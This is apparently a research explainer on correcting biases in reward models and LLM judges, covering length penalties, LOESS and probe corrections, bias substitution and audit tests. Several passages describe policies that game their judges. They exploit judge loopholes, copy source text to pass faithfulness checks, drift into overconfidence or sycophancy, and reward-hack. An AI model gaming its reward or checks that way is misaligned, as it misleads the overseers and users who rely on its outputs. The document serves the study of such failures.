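| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8 the policies were also slightly more confident, much less accurate on TriviaQA, and worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. MMLU accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy showed no clear trend, possibly because the starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when questioned. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature, so they classify λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. The changes at λ = 4 are of borderline statistical significance, which they attribute to having only four seeds.

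A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the λ = 8 policies.

### Redirected pressure or just shorter answers

The runs without a penalty used the same reward model and the same training, but their confidence, accuracy and calibration stayed at the starting model's levels. The harm therefore comes from the penalty, not from training against this reward model in general.

It is less clear whether the penalty did harm by redirecting pressure onto confidence. The policies' stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while their accuracy fell by 15. Their overconfidence, the gap between the two, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that increase came from the fall in accuracy.

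Training also put little pressure on length for a penalty to redirect. Without a penalty, it lengthened the answers by just 12 tokens. At λ = 4, answers returned to about their starting length, and the losses were within noise. Damage was clear at λ = 8, where answers were about 11% shorter than the starting model's. The larger penalty may therefore have replaced a bias towards long answers with one towards short answers.

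Shorter answers might lower accuracy directly. A policy that has learned to write as little as possible may leave out a step it needs to reach the answer, or give a fragment that the grader rejects. The MMLU score stayed stable, which Lamparth and colleagues take as a sign that general capability was intact. But an MMLU answer is a single letter and can't be shortened, so one would expect a stable score on either explanation. The wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8, from 0.29 to 0.52, also suggests that the four runs differed a lot, so a specific breakdown in one or two of them could have strongly affected the average.

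Refusals are another possibility, since the grader would mark them wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals but think an increase is unlikely. The confidence scores support this view, because they would hardly average 84% if the policy had begun to decline questions.

A two-by-two experiment could distinguish between the explanations. The developer would train policies with and without the length penalty, using both the original reward model and a version corrected for its bias towards confidence. If the reward for confidence drives the change, the penalty should do much less harm with the corrected version. If brevity itself is the cause, the harm should be about the same with both. A check that needs no further training would be to limit the λ = 0 policies to the length of the λ = 8 answers and see whether their accuracy falls too.

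As a different test, Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward model gives more confident answers higher scores than less confident ones of the same length, and they expect that it does. This would show that the incentive exists, but the same incentive was present at λ = 0, where confidence did not rise.

The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and all the TriviaQA results depend on a single grader. The policies trained on open-ended instructions, but the confidence measurements come from trivia questions. It is unknown whether the answers to those instructions became more assertive in tone. The result shows that a standard length penalty can do serious damage that the obvious checks miss, but it is weaker evidence for how the damage occurs.

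### Length, hedging and sycophancy

The formula predicts that a length penalty will raise confidence if shorter answers are more confident. They probably are, because hedging takes words. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models add qualifications and elaborations when they are uncertain, and that these longer answers are also less accurate.

Reward models also favour confident answers. In Leng and colleagues (2025), reward models scored the same answer higher when a higher confidence figure followed it, and all five reward models in Fein and colleagues' hedging test penalised hedged answers. Part of this probably comes from the annotators, since human raters also mark down expressions of uncertainty. The hedging phrase in Fein and colleagues' test is about a dozen tokens long, so with λ = 8, dropping it reduces the length penalty by roughly one point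 and also avoids whatever the reward model deducts for the hedge.

Sycophancy may be linked to length in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined this in data that Cheng and colleagues (2026) had collected from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, so an answer that endorses the writer's behaviour is probably sycophantic. This left 14,375 open-ended answers from eight models. An LLM judge had labelled 38.7% of them as endorsing the writer's behaviour.

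Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others after controlling for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), plausibly because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them. At λ = 8, this difference of roughly 30 tokens would give the endorsing answer an advantage of about 2.4 points.

The dataset also contains each model's separate verdict on whether the writer was at fault. Verdicts that cleared the writer had no reliable link with length (15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). But these verdicts came from a different query and matched the endorsement label for only 72.1% of the answers. An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues described a link between length and sycophancy that reverses when human and LLM judges disagree. The current version omits this claim, and neither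 of its two labels comes from a human annotator.

It's risky to predict from this association that a length penalty will make a policy more sycophantic. Each model answered each post once, so the analysis compares different models' answers to the same post. The drift under optimisation depends on how length correlates with endorsement among one policy's answers to the same prompt, and that correlation could be different.

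Other findings on the link between length and sycophancy are mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained models to be warmer, their answers became more sycophantic but shorter (734 characters, compared with 877). Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model through verbosity also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit it through sycophancy also became more verbose. With such a policy, a length correction might well reduce sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, the sycophancy score did not clearly change, but it measured whether a policy abandons a correct answer when questioned, not whether it endorses someone's bad behaviour.

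### Substitution in other experiments

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides independent evidence that blocking one exploit can lead a policy to another. The researchers trained policies with GRPO against an LLM judge that had several loopholes, which are patterns in an answer that can make the judge wrongly accept it. They predicted which loophole a policy would exploit first from each loophole's exposure, which combines how often the policy already produces the pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Predictions based on exposure were correct in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred, compared with 6 for predictions based on the judge's false acceptance rate alone.

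Masking the loophole with the highest false acceptance rate didn't change which one the policy exploited, but masking the one with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and moved it to another loophole. This shift is closer to redirected pressure than the length-penalty result is, because the policy took up another way of getting answers accepted. It also fits the formula for the optimal policy, in which an answer's probability depends on both its reference probability and its score, whereas an audit of the judge alone covers only the score.

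All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, where GRPO's rescaling gives more weight to a rare success. A passing answer is one standard deviation above the group's mean if half the answers pass, and three above if one in ten passes.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from documents supplied by a search. Developers can reward the model for faithfulness by having a small checker compare each statement in its answer with the documents. The easiest way to pass is to copy sentences from the documents, and policies trained on this reward learned to do so. The usual defences only moved the exploit elsewhere. Copying also has a drawback for readers. In earlier work on generative search, answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to people.

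Miao and colleagues (2025) retested a length penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. The policies still got worse late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't check whether they were more frequent than in a policy trained without the penalty, so long training may have caused them instead. If the penalty was the cause, its side effects are hard to predict, since refusing too often is nearly the opposite of the earlier overconfidence, although both make answers shorter.

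In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to respond the same way across related prompts or repeated samples. They applied these methods to open models that they had first fine-tuned to have one fault, such as sycophancy or reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). Reward hacking decreased in 63% of runs, but sycophancy decreased in only 25%. One method, which keeps a model's activations the same whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue, lowered reward hacking by 55.2 points on average and raised sycophancy by 18.8. They suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit that consistency training reinforces, whereas reward hacking varies from one answer to the next.

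Lamparth and colleagues list this as an earlier, unnamed case of substitution, but that stretches the term because the two faults were in different models, so no model exchanged one for the other. Sycophancy also increased only in models without instruction tuning. For Llama 3.1, the average change was +19.8 points in the base version and −0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. In a more relevant side experiment, Africa and Mani used the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment to select answers, then trained on those answers. This again reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy, so selection with that reward model can strengthen sycophancy in a policy that already has it.

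The idea that biases come in groups predates this work on language models. Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on pictures with more than one misleading cue. When they suppressed one known cue, the classifiers relied more on another than after ordinary training. Their method changed the classifier itself, whereas subtracting a length term from a judge's score leaves the judge's other weights unchanged, and the drift comes from the policy. The image result is therefore a closer precedent for judges that developers correct by retraining. An audit of a retrained judge on fixed answers could detect the substitution if it also measured the other features.

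*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the image result with a simple linear model. As training covers more of the misleading cues, accuracy on the worst-affected group of images never falls, but accuracy on other groups can. In this model, correcting several biases at once is therefore safer than correcting one, even if the list is incomplete. But the model fixes the groups of images in advance and doesn't include a policy that writes new answers in response to the correction.

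## When the corrected bias returns or reverses

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. After a length correction, a judge can still favour longer answers, or start to favour shorter ones, even though its scores no longer correlate with length on the audit set. One cause is that audits usually pool answers to many prompts, whereas best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Another is that a correction that works on one set of answers can fail on the answers a policy writes.

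### Pooled and within-prompt bias

Suppose an audit set contains two prompts with two answers each.

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score | Length correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 3 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |

Across the four answers, length and score have a correlation of 0.89, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.008 points per token. A developer who takes this for a length bias subtracts 0.008 points per token from each score. The correlation across the four answers is then exactly zero, and the judge passes the audit.

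But the original judge had no length bias that a policy could exploit, because it gave both answers to each prompt the same score. It only scored the answers to prompt B higher than the answers to prompt A. After the correction, the shorter answer to each prompt scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.25, the optimal policy gives the shorter one 96% of the time.

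The pooled slope went wrong because it mixes two slopes. The within-prompt slope measures how the score changes with length among answers to one prompt. The between-prompt slope measures how a prompt's average score changes with the average length of its answers. For a single feature,

pooled slope = w × within-prompt slope + (1 − w) × between-prompt slope,

where w is the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts. Here w is 0.2, the within-prompt slope is 0 and the between-prompt slope is 0.01 (2 points over 200 tokens), which gives 0.008. Lamparth and colleagues derive the version for several features. A policy can't choose its prompts, so only the within-prompt part affects what it learns. They expect the two parts to differ a lot for length, because the difficulty of a prompt affects how long its answers are.

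The between-prompt slope is also partly arbitrary, because human comparisons don't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores. A second reward model could score every answer to prompt A two points higher, fit the same comparisons and lead to the same policy. But this model scores all four answers at 3, so its pooled slope is zero and the developer doesn't correct it. Correcting only the first model means that the two no longer lead to the same policy.

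Pooling can also hide a bias. Suppose a judge gives the two answers to prompt A scores of 2 and 3, and the two answers to prompt B scores of 1.5 and 2.5. The pooled slope is zero, although the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. This judge would pass a pooled audit without any correction, and a policy trained against it would learn to write longer answers.

An auditor can avoid both errors by subtracting each prompt's average from the lengths and scores before fitting the line, or by computing a correlation for each prompt and averaging the results. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used the second method on sets of eight answers to the same prompt, but later work often reports a single overall figure. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation between score and length on the RM-Bench benchmark of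 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for the corrected one. The paper also reports results for policies trained against the corrected model, but the correlations alone can't show how much of the bias, or of the reduction, lies within prompts.

### What the LOESS curve assumes

The LOESS correction subtracts the typical score at each length, so it depends on which answers are used to estimate that score. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) pool all the scored answers they have, which number 5,970 on the RewardBench benchmark and about 300,000 when they prepare training data. They assume that longer answers to a given prompt are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones.

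Longer answers are sometimes more complete, but the correction can go wrong even if the assumption holds. The assumption is about answers to the same prompt, but the curve also compares answers to different prompts. If the prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores, the curve rises with length for a reason unrelated to length bias, as in the example with prompts A and B.

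Huang and colleagues nevertheless obtained good results with their correction. On RewardBench, it raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. In another test, which is close to optimisation, a policy wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the corrected reward model's scores determined which answers counted as better. They then trained the policy on these preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than with uncorrected scores. A pooled curve can therefore help even when comparisons are between answers to the same prompt.

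### Two corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues tested the LOESS correction again, along with the linear probe, which removes a length direction from a reward model's activations. They used four reward models they consider state of the art, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, as well as the older DeBERTa model. A small policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts were open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The researchers fitted each correction on some of the prompts and tested it on separate sets of 512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K.

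LOESS succeeded by the pooled measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations within prompts and the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's picks against the same model's picks before the correction. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model, AlpacaEval | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, LOESS | Correlation, probe | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, probe |
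|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |

After the LOESS correction, all four leading models favoured shorter answers to a given prompt. The three Skywork models had favoured longer ones before. In three of the four leading models, the correlation with length ended up further from zero than before the correction.

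Best-of-64 selection magnifies the effect of these small correlations. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, the best of 64 answers would score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average for its prompt. With the corrected correlation of −0.228, that answer would also be about half a standard deviation shorter than average, whereas with the original correlation of +0.088 it would have been a fifth of a standard deviation longer.

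The Allen model already favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt, and LOESS made this preference stronger. The curve that LOESS subtracted must therefore have risen with length, at least over most of the range. The model thus looked biased towards long answers in the pooled data, even though it favoured short ones within prompts.

On the maths problems, LOESS pushed the leading models the other way.

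| Reward model, GSM8K | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, LOESS | Correlation, probe | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, LOESS | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Llama 8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
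| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |

The four leading models had almost no length bias on these problems, and LOESS made all of them prefer longer solutions. A likely reason is that hard problems need longer solutions and a small policy gets more hard problems wrong. Long solutions then score lower on average across problems, so the LOESS curve slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length. DeBERTa strongly preferred longer solutions to the same problem, and LOESS removed nearly all of that preference.

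The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. On AlpacaEval, LOESS significantly lowered the win rate for the Allen model and Skywork Qwen 8B, and significantly raised it for DeBERTa and Skywork Qwen 0.6B. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the Allen model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

### Why the probe did better

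The probe brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, without reversing its sign for any of them, and significantly raised the win rate for four. The difference probably comes from how each correction gets its estimate. The probe gets its direction from long and short answers to the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out.

The evidence for the probe is weaker on GSM8K. DeBERTa's accuracy rose by 3.6 points, but the other four models' accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, so the AlpacaEval win rate is the only evidence that the three Skywork models improved.

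The Allen model is the exception. The probe almost eliminated its preference for shorter answers, yet its win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result on AlpacaEval for either correction. LOESS gave Skywork Qwen 0.6B the largest length bias of any model on AlpacaEval, yet that model's win rate rose. A within-prompt correlation measures length bias better than a pooled one, but it doesn't measure whether the judge picks better answers after the correction than before.

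The win rate itself may cause part of the mismatch. Lamparth and colleagues point out that even the length-controlled win rate varies with answer length, so a corrected model could win or lose some comparisons merely because it picks answers of a different length.

There are three further reasons for caution. First, the LOESS method has a constant that sets the strength of the correction, and Lamparth and colleagues left it at 1 for every model. By a rough linear estimate, a third of the full correction would have brought Skywork Qwen 8B's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval close to zero. But the full correction had removed the pooled correlation, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have no reason to try a weaker one. For the Allen model, any weaker correction would still have pushed in the wrong direction. Second, the experiment tracked only length, so it can't show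 whether other features, such as confidence, also changed where the win rate fell. Third, the probe and the re-test share authors, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Sensitivity to the audit set

Even an auditor who compares answers only within prompts has to choose which answers to use. Lamparth and colleagues construct an example with a single prompt, where pooling can't cause any trouble, and show that this choice alone can decide whether a correction helps or harms. The judge's score is

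length + confidence + quality + length²,

and the true reward is quality. The features are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, so an answer of average length has length 0. Among the reference policy's answers, length has a correlation of 0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality. (The paper leaves the features abstract; "length", "confidence" and "quality" are labels for its two spurious features and one relevant one.)

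Because of the squared term, the judge's score falls as answers get longer up to a length of −0.5, then rises. An auditor who tests mostly short answers will conclude that the judge favours brevity, while one who tests answers of average length will conclude that it favours length. Each auditor then corrects the score by subtracting the judge's estimated reliance on length times the answer's length. The table compares the optimal policy under each corrected judge with the optimal policy under the uncorrected one, with β at 4.

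| Average length in the audit set | Estimated reliance on length | Change in true reward | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.399 | +0.140 | +0.210 |
| 0 | +1.000 | −0.100 | −0.150 |

In the first row, the estimated reliance is negative, so subtracting it adds 1.399 points per unit of length. The policy writes longer answers, and since these are slightly better on average, the true reward rises. In the second row, the correction subtracts one point per unit of length, the policy writes shorter answers, and the true reward falls. Confidence changes in both cases, so the second correction is bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues call the first a contaminated success, because it raises the true reward but also changes a spurious feature that it did not target. At an average length of about −0.35, the estimated reliance is zero and the correction has no effect.

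Both corrections pass their own audit, but the harmful one comes from the more representative audit set, whose average answer length matches the reference policy's. Sampling audit answers from the reference policy therefore does not guarantee that a correction will help. The helpful correction made the judge reward length more, which developers would not consider removing a length bias.

To check the algebra, Lamparth and colleagues fitted reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, 50 times for each row. The average changes matched the predictions to within 0.001. This confirms the formulas but doesn't show that real judges behave like the one in the example.

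Real judges respond to length non-linearly, though not necessarily enough to reverse a bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2026), who found that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A correction based on a straight line fitted to short answers would then penalise longer ones too much, as in the earlier example of a bonus that stops at 300 words.

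The LOESS results also suggest that the choice of audit set matters for real reward models, since the same method left the leading models with opposite preferences on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. But the test prompts changed along with the fitting prompts. Isolating the effect of the audit set would require fitting a curve on each collection and applying both curves to the same policy's answers.

The value of length also varies from prompt to prompt, so a correction that is right on average can still be wrong for many of them. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of making reward models less dependent on length. One balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and the other had the model compute separate scores for length and content. Both lowered the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy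 and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. An audit on a fixed set could reveal this overcorrection if the auditor looked at those prompts separately.

### Judges facing newer models

A study of accuracy provides independent evidence that a judge's performance depends on which model wrote the answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on answers from older models can still evaluate answers from newer ones. They used olympiad-style maths problems from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. The correct answers to both are known, so the judges' verdicts can be checked against them.

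They divided nine models into a weak and a strong group. On a single attempt at the maths problems, the four weak models solved between 17% and 26%, and the five strong ones between 42% and 50%. The strong models are mostly newer, although Qwen 2.5 (September 2024), a strong model, is older than Ministral 8B (October 2024), a weak one. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one.

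Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, each in three ways: by imitating a stronger judge's correct verdicts, by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, and by both methods together. The table shows the DPO results, in percentage points of accuracy, on maths problems that the judges had not seen in training.

| Judge | Trained on weak models' answers: accuracy on strong minus weak answers | Gain on strong answers from training on strong answers instead | Change on weak answers from the same switch |
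|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

Across all nine combinations of judge and training method, judges trained on weak models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on strong models' answers. Training on strong answers instead raised accuracy on strong answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on weak answers by −3.3 to +2.1 points. The results on MMLU-Pro were broadly similar.

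The judges were usually most accurate on the kind of answers they had trained on. Those trained on strong answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones in eight of the nine cases, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Harder-to-spot mistakes in strong models' answers therefore can't fully explain the first column of the table, since they should have made these judges do worse on strong answers too.

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy rather than any particular bias, and the strong models had not been optimised against these judges. Their results show that a judge can become less reliable just because the answers change. The drop in accuracy could well be larger when a policy is trained against the judge, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates.

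Updating a judge can recover much of the loss. After further training on strong answers, two of the three DPO judges first trained on weak answers came within a point of the judges trained only on strong answers. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, made up about half the difference.

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from the judges' training data. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on these familiar ones, by up to 10.2 points. An auditor who collects new answers but reuses questions from a judge's training will therefore tend to overestimate its accuracy on unseen questions.

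## What evidence would show that a bias is gone

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed audit can't reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes answers worse. They also prove that two measurements are enough to distinguish these cases. Both compare the policy optimised against the corrected judge with the policy optimised against the original judge. The first is the change in true reward, and the second is off-target drift, the change in the average of each spurious feature that the correction did not target.

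### Why two measurements are enough

| True reward | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

The sufficiency theorem (Theorem 3.10 in the paper) states that knowing both quantities is enough to assign the right label. The proof is short because the labels are defined using only those two quantities and no outcome fits two cells. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer made the correction, so the test works equally well for a subtracted length term, a new prompt or a retrained judge.

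The label "harmful bias substitution" describes an outcome, whatever its cause. For example, it applies to the GRPO runs with the larger length penalty whichever explanation of the damage is right.

The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true reward, which is the hardest requirement to meet in practice. It also assumes an agreed list of spurious features. The developer would not detect drift in an unlisted feature, so they can claim only that no listed feature drifted.

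Some features are hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who searched automatically for attributes that the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment rewards but a strong LLM judge dislikes. Ten of 17 candidates met both criteria, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy need not learn every bias of its reward model, so a search like this can extend the list of features but can't replace measuring the policy itself.

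The developer must also decide which listed features are spurious. Under the formal definition, a feature is relevant if it carries some information about quality, as length often does, and drift in relevant features is ignored. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their labels therefore understate substitution.

Finally, the theorem works with averages. Suppose a policy gets half its answers right and states 90% confidence in the right ones and 60% in the wrong ones. If it later states 75% in both, its average confidence hasn't changed, but readers can no longer use its confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that biases in length, confidence and sycophancy mostly do shift the average. Averages can also hide losses of true reward. If one answer in a hundred becomes five points worse on a ten-point scale, the average falls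 by only 0.05.

### Turning the theorem into a test

The developer optimises the same reference policy against the original judge and, separately, against the corrected one, with the same prompts and settings. Best-of-N takes little compute, because every version of the judge can score the same pool of sampled answers. It is also cruder, because it takes the top answer regardless of β, and the pool may lack rare answers that training would make common. Drawing an answer from the pool with probability proportional to exp(score / β) comes closer to the optimal policy as the pool grows.

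Training takes more effort, and each judge needs several runs. In the GRPO experiment, testing on 1,000 TriviaQA questions would give a sampling error of about three percentage points either way in a policy's accuracy, so the wide interval at λ = 8 came mostly from differences between runs.

Next, the developer measures the features of both policies' answers to new prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. After a length correction, measuring length shows whether the correction worked, while confidence and sycophancy are the features most likely to have drifted. The developer could reuse the confidence and sycophancy measures from the GRPO experiment, although the confidence measure would miss a policy that sounds more certain without stating higher probabilities.

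True reward has to come from something other than the judges being compared, because scoring both policies with the corrected judge would favour the policy that was trained to score well with it.

A correction often also shrinks the spread of the scores. This acts partly like a higher β, so some of the measured change may come from weaker optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set before and after the correction, or rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread.

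The spread can also grow. In one of their examples, with the features labelled as before, subtracting the length term raises the standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41. Longer answers in the example tend to be worse and less confident, so the reward for length had partly cancelled the judge's other preferences. (GRPO rescales the scores itself, so for GRPO it is more useful to report each finished policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.)

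The developer then repeats everything with a reference policy of a different lineage, such as a Qwen model after a Llama model. The same correction to the same judge can help one policy and harm another, because drift depends on how features correlate in a policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite Malik and colleagues (2026), who found that a reward model's high benchmark score may not carry over to training when the reward model and the policy have different origins. The developer needs at least two reference policies, and even if those two agree, a third policy could give a different result.

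When a correction is estimated from data, the developer can also build it separately from two audit sets, such as one with human labels and one with labels from an LLM, and check whether the outcome changes.

### A classification with invented numbers

Suppose a developer corrects a judge's length bias, then optimises one policy against the original judge and another against the corrected one. Experts rate the answers out of ten without knowing which policy produced them. The standard errors include variation between training runs.

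| Measure | Original judge | Corrected judge | Change | Standard error | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 210 | 175 | −35 | 4 | ±7.8 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 78.0 | 79.0 | +1.0 | 0.6 | ±1.2 |
| Correct answers dropped when questioned (%) | 31.0 | 31.4 | +0.4 | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| Expert rating | 6.40 | 6.58 | +0.18 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it lies within a band set by its standard error (±1.96 standard errors at 95% confidence). The increase in the rating is outside its band, and the changes in confidence and sycophancy are within theirs, so the correction counts as a success.

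Now suppose the developer doubles the number of runs and prompts and gets the same averages. The standard errors shrink by a factor of √2, so the band for confidence narrows to ±0.8. The rise of 1.0 now falls outside the band, so the label changes to contaminated success. The policies have not changed, but the developer has lost the better label by collecting more data. Under this rule, a small study is more likely to miss a drift, although it is also more likely to miss a gain.

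A better rule for drift would set an acceptable limit in advance, say two points, and count the correction as a success only if the whole 95% interval lies within it. In the smaller study, the interval for confidence runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so the result is undecided. In the larger study, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 for confidence and from −1.0 to 1.8 for sycophancy, so the correction passes. The drift in confidence is real but too small to matter. Lamparth and colleagues allow bands based on effect size and note that these can disagree with the default in borderline cases, but their rule checks only whether the estimated change lies within the band, not whether the whole interval does.

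True reward can also be borderline. If the rating in the smaller study had risen by only 0.12, the gain would be within its band and the label would be "no effect". If confidence had also risen by 1.3 points instead of 1.0, the label would be neutral bias substitution, even though the best estimate would still be that the correction improved the answers.

The GRPO runs at λ = 4 are a real example of this. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy both lie within 95% bands, so the result would be "no effect" under the default rule. But Lamparth and colleagues describe λ = 4 as partway to substitution. The accuracy figures are consistent with both a small gain and a loss of nearly ten points, so "undecided" is the most accurate label.

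Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has drifted and each independent test has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% for two features, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A false alarm makes a success count as a contaminated success, and an overcorrection count as bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept these errors because they would rather report a drift that isn't there than miss a real one.

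The usual remedy is to widen the bands, from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81 when there are ten features. In the larger study, the band for confidence would then be ±1.2, and the correction would count as a success again. The rule with a limit set in advance needs no such adjustment, because a correction passes only if every feature passes. Adding features therefore can't raise the chance of wrongly declaring success, though it does make success harder to establish.

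### Too large a dose or the wrong target

When a correction lowers true reward, the developer may have applied too much of it or removed something that was informative about quality. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues propose repeating the test with a fraction *c* of the correction, for several values of *c* between 0 and 1. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than the original judge does, the full correction was too large. If none does, they conclude that the correction removed something informative.

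Suppose the best length for an answer is 180 words, and true reward is 7 − (length − 180)² / 4000. A policy optimised against the original judge writes 220-word answers and gets a true reward of 6.6. With the full correction, it writes 120-word answers and gets 6.1, so the correction appears to have failed. With half the correction, it writes 170-word answers and gets almost 7.0.

A sweep that finds no better dose is harder to interpret. In another of their examples, length is purely spurious but goes together with quality in the reference policy's answers. The features follow a normal distribution, and both the judge's score and the true reward are weighted sums of them. The result is then

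change in true reward = −*c* × (weight of length in the score) × (weight of quality) × (correlation of length and quality) / β.

If the correlation is positive, every correction does harm in proportion to its size. This is true even though length adds nothing to the true reward by itself, which makes the target a real bias. The sweep can therefore show whether a weaker correction would solve the problem, but not why a stronger one fails. To find out whether length itself matters, the developer would have to change length alone, for example by asking raters to compare answers with padded versions of the same answers.

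The GRPO experiment tested only two penalties, and neither raised accuracy. Smaller penalties remain untested. A developer who tries many penalty sizes should confirm the best one on new prompts and new runs, because the highest of ten noisy results tends to look better than it is.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training, and found that none reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. Another 12 report gains for optimised policies, but not how those policies drifted across a stated list of features. The remaining 13 don't measure true reward on an optimised policy. None of the 30 measured the confidence of optimised policies, even though a length correction discourages hedging.

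The survey records what developers reported, so it can't show how often their corrections fail. The count of five also needs care, because one bad setting is enough for a correction to be included. Two of the five, the LOESS correction and the linear probe, are included because of the re-test by Lamparth and colleagues, in which the probe mostly did well. For the twelve with reported gains, the evidence is consistent with a clean success, a contaminated success or even harmful substitution, presumably because a higher win rate may reflect the bias of the judge that awarded it.

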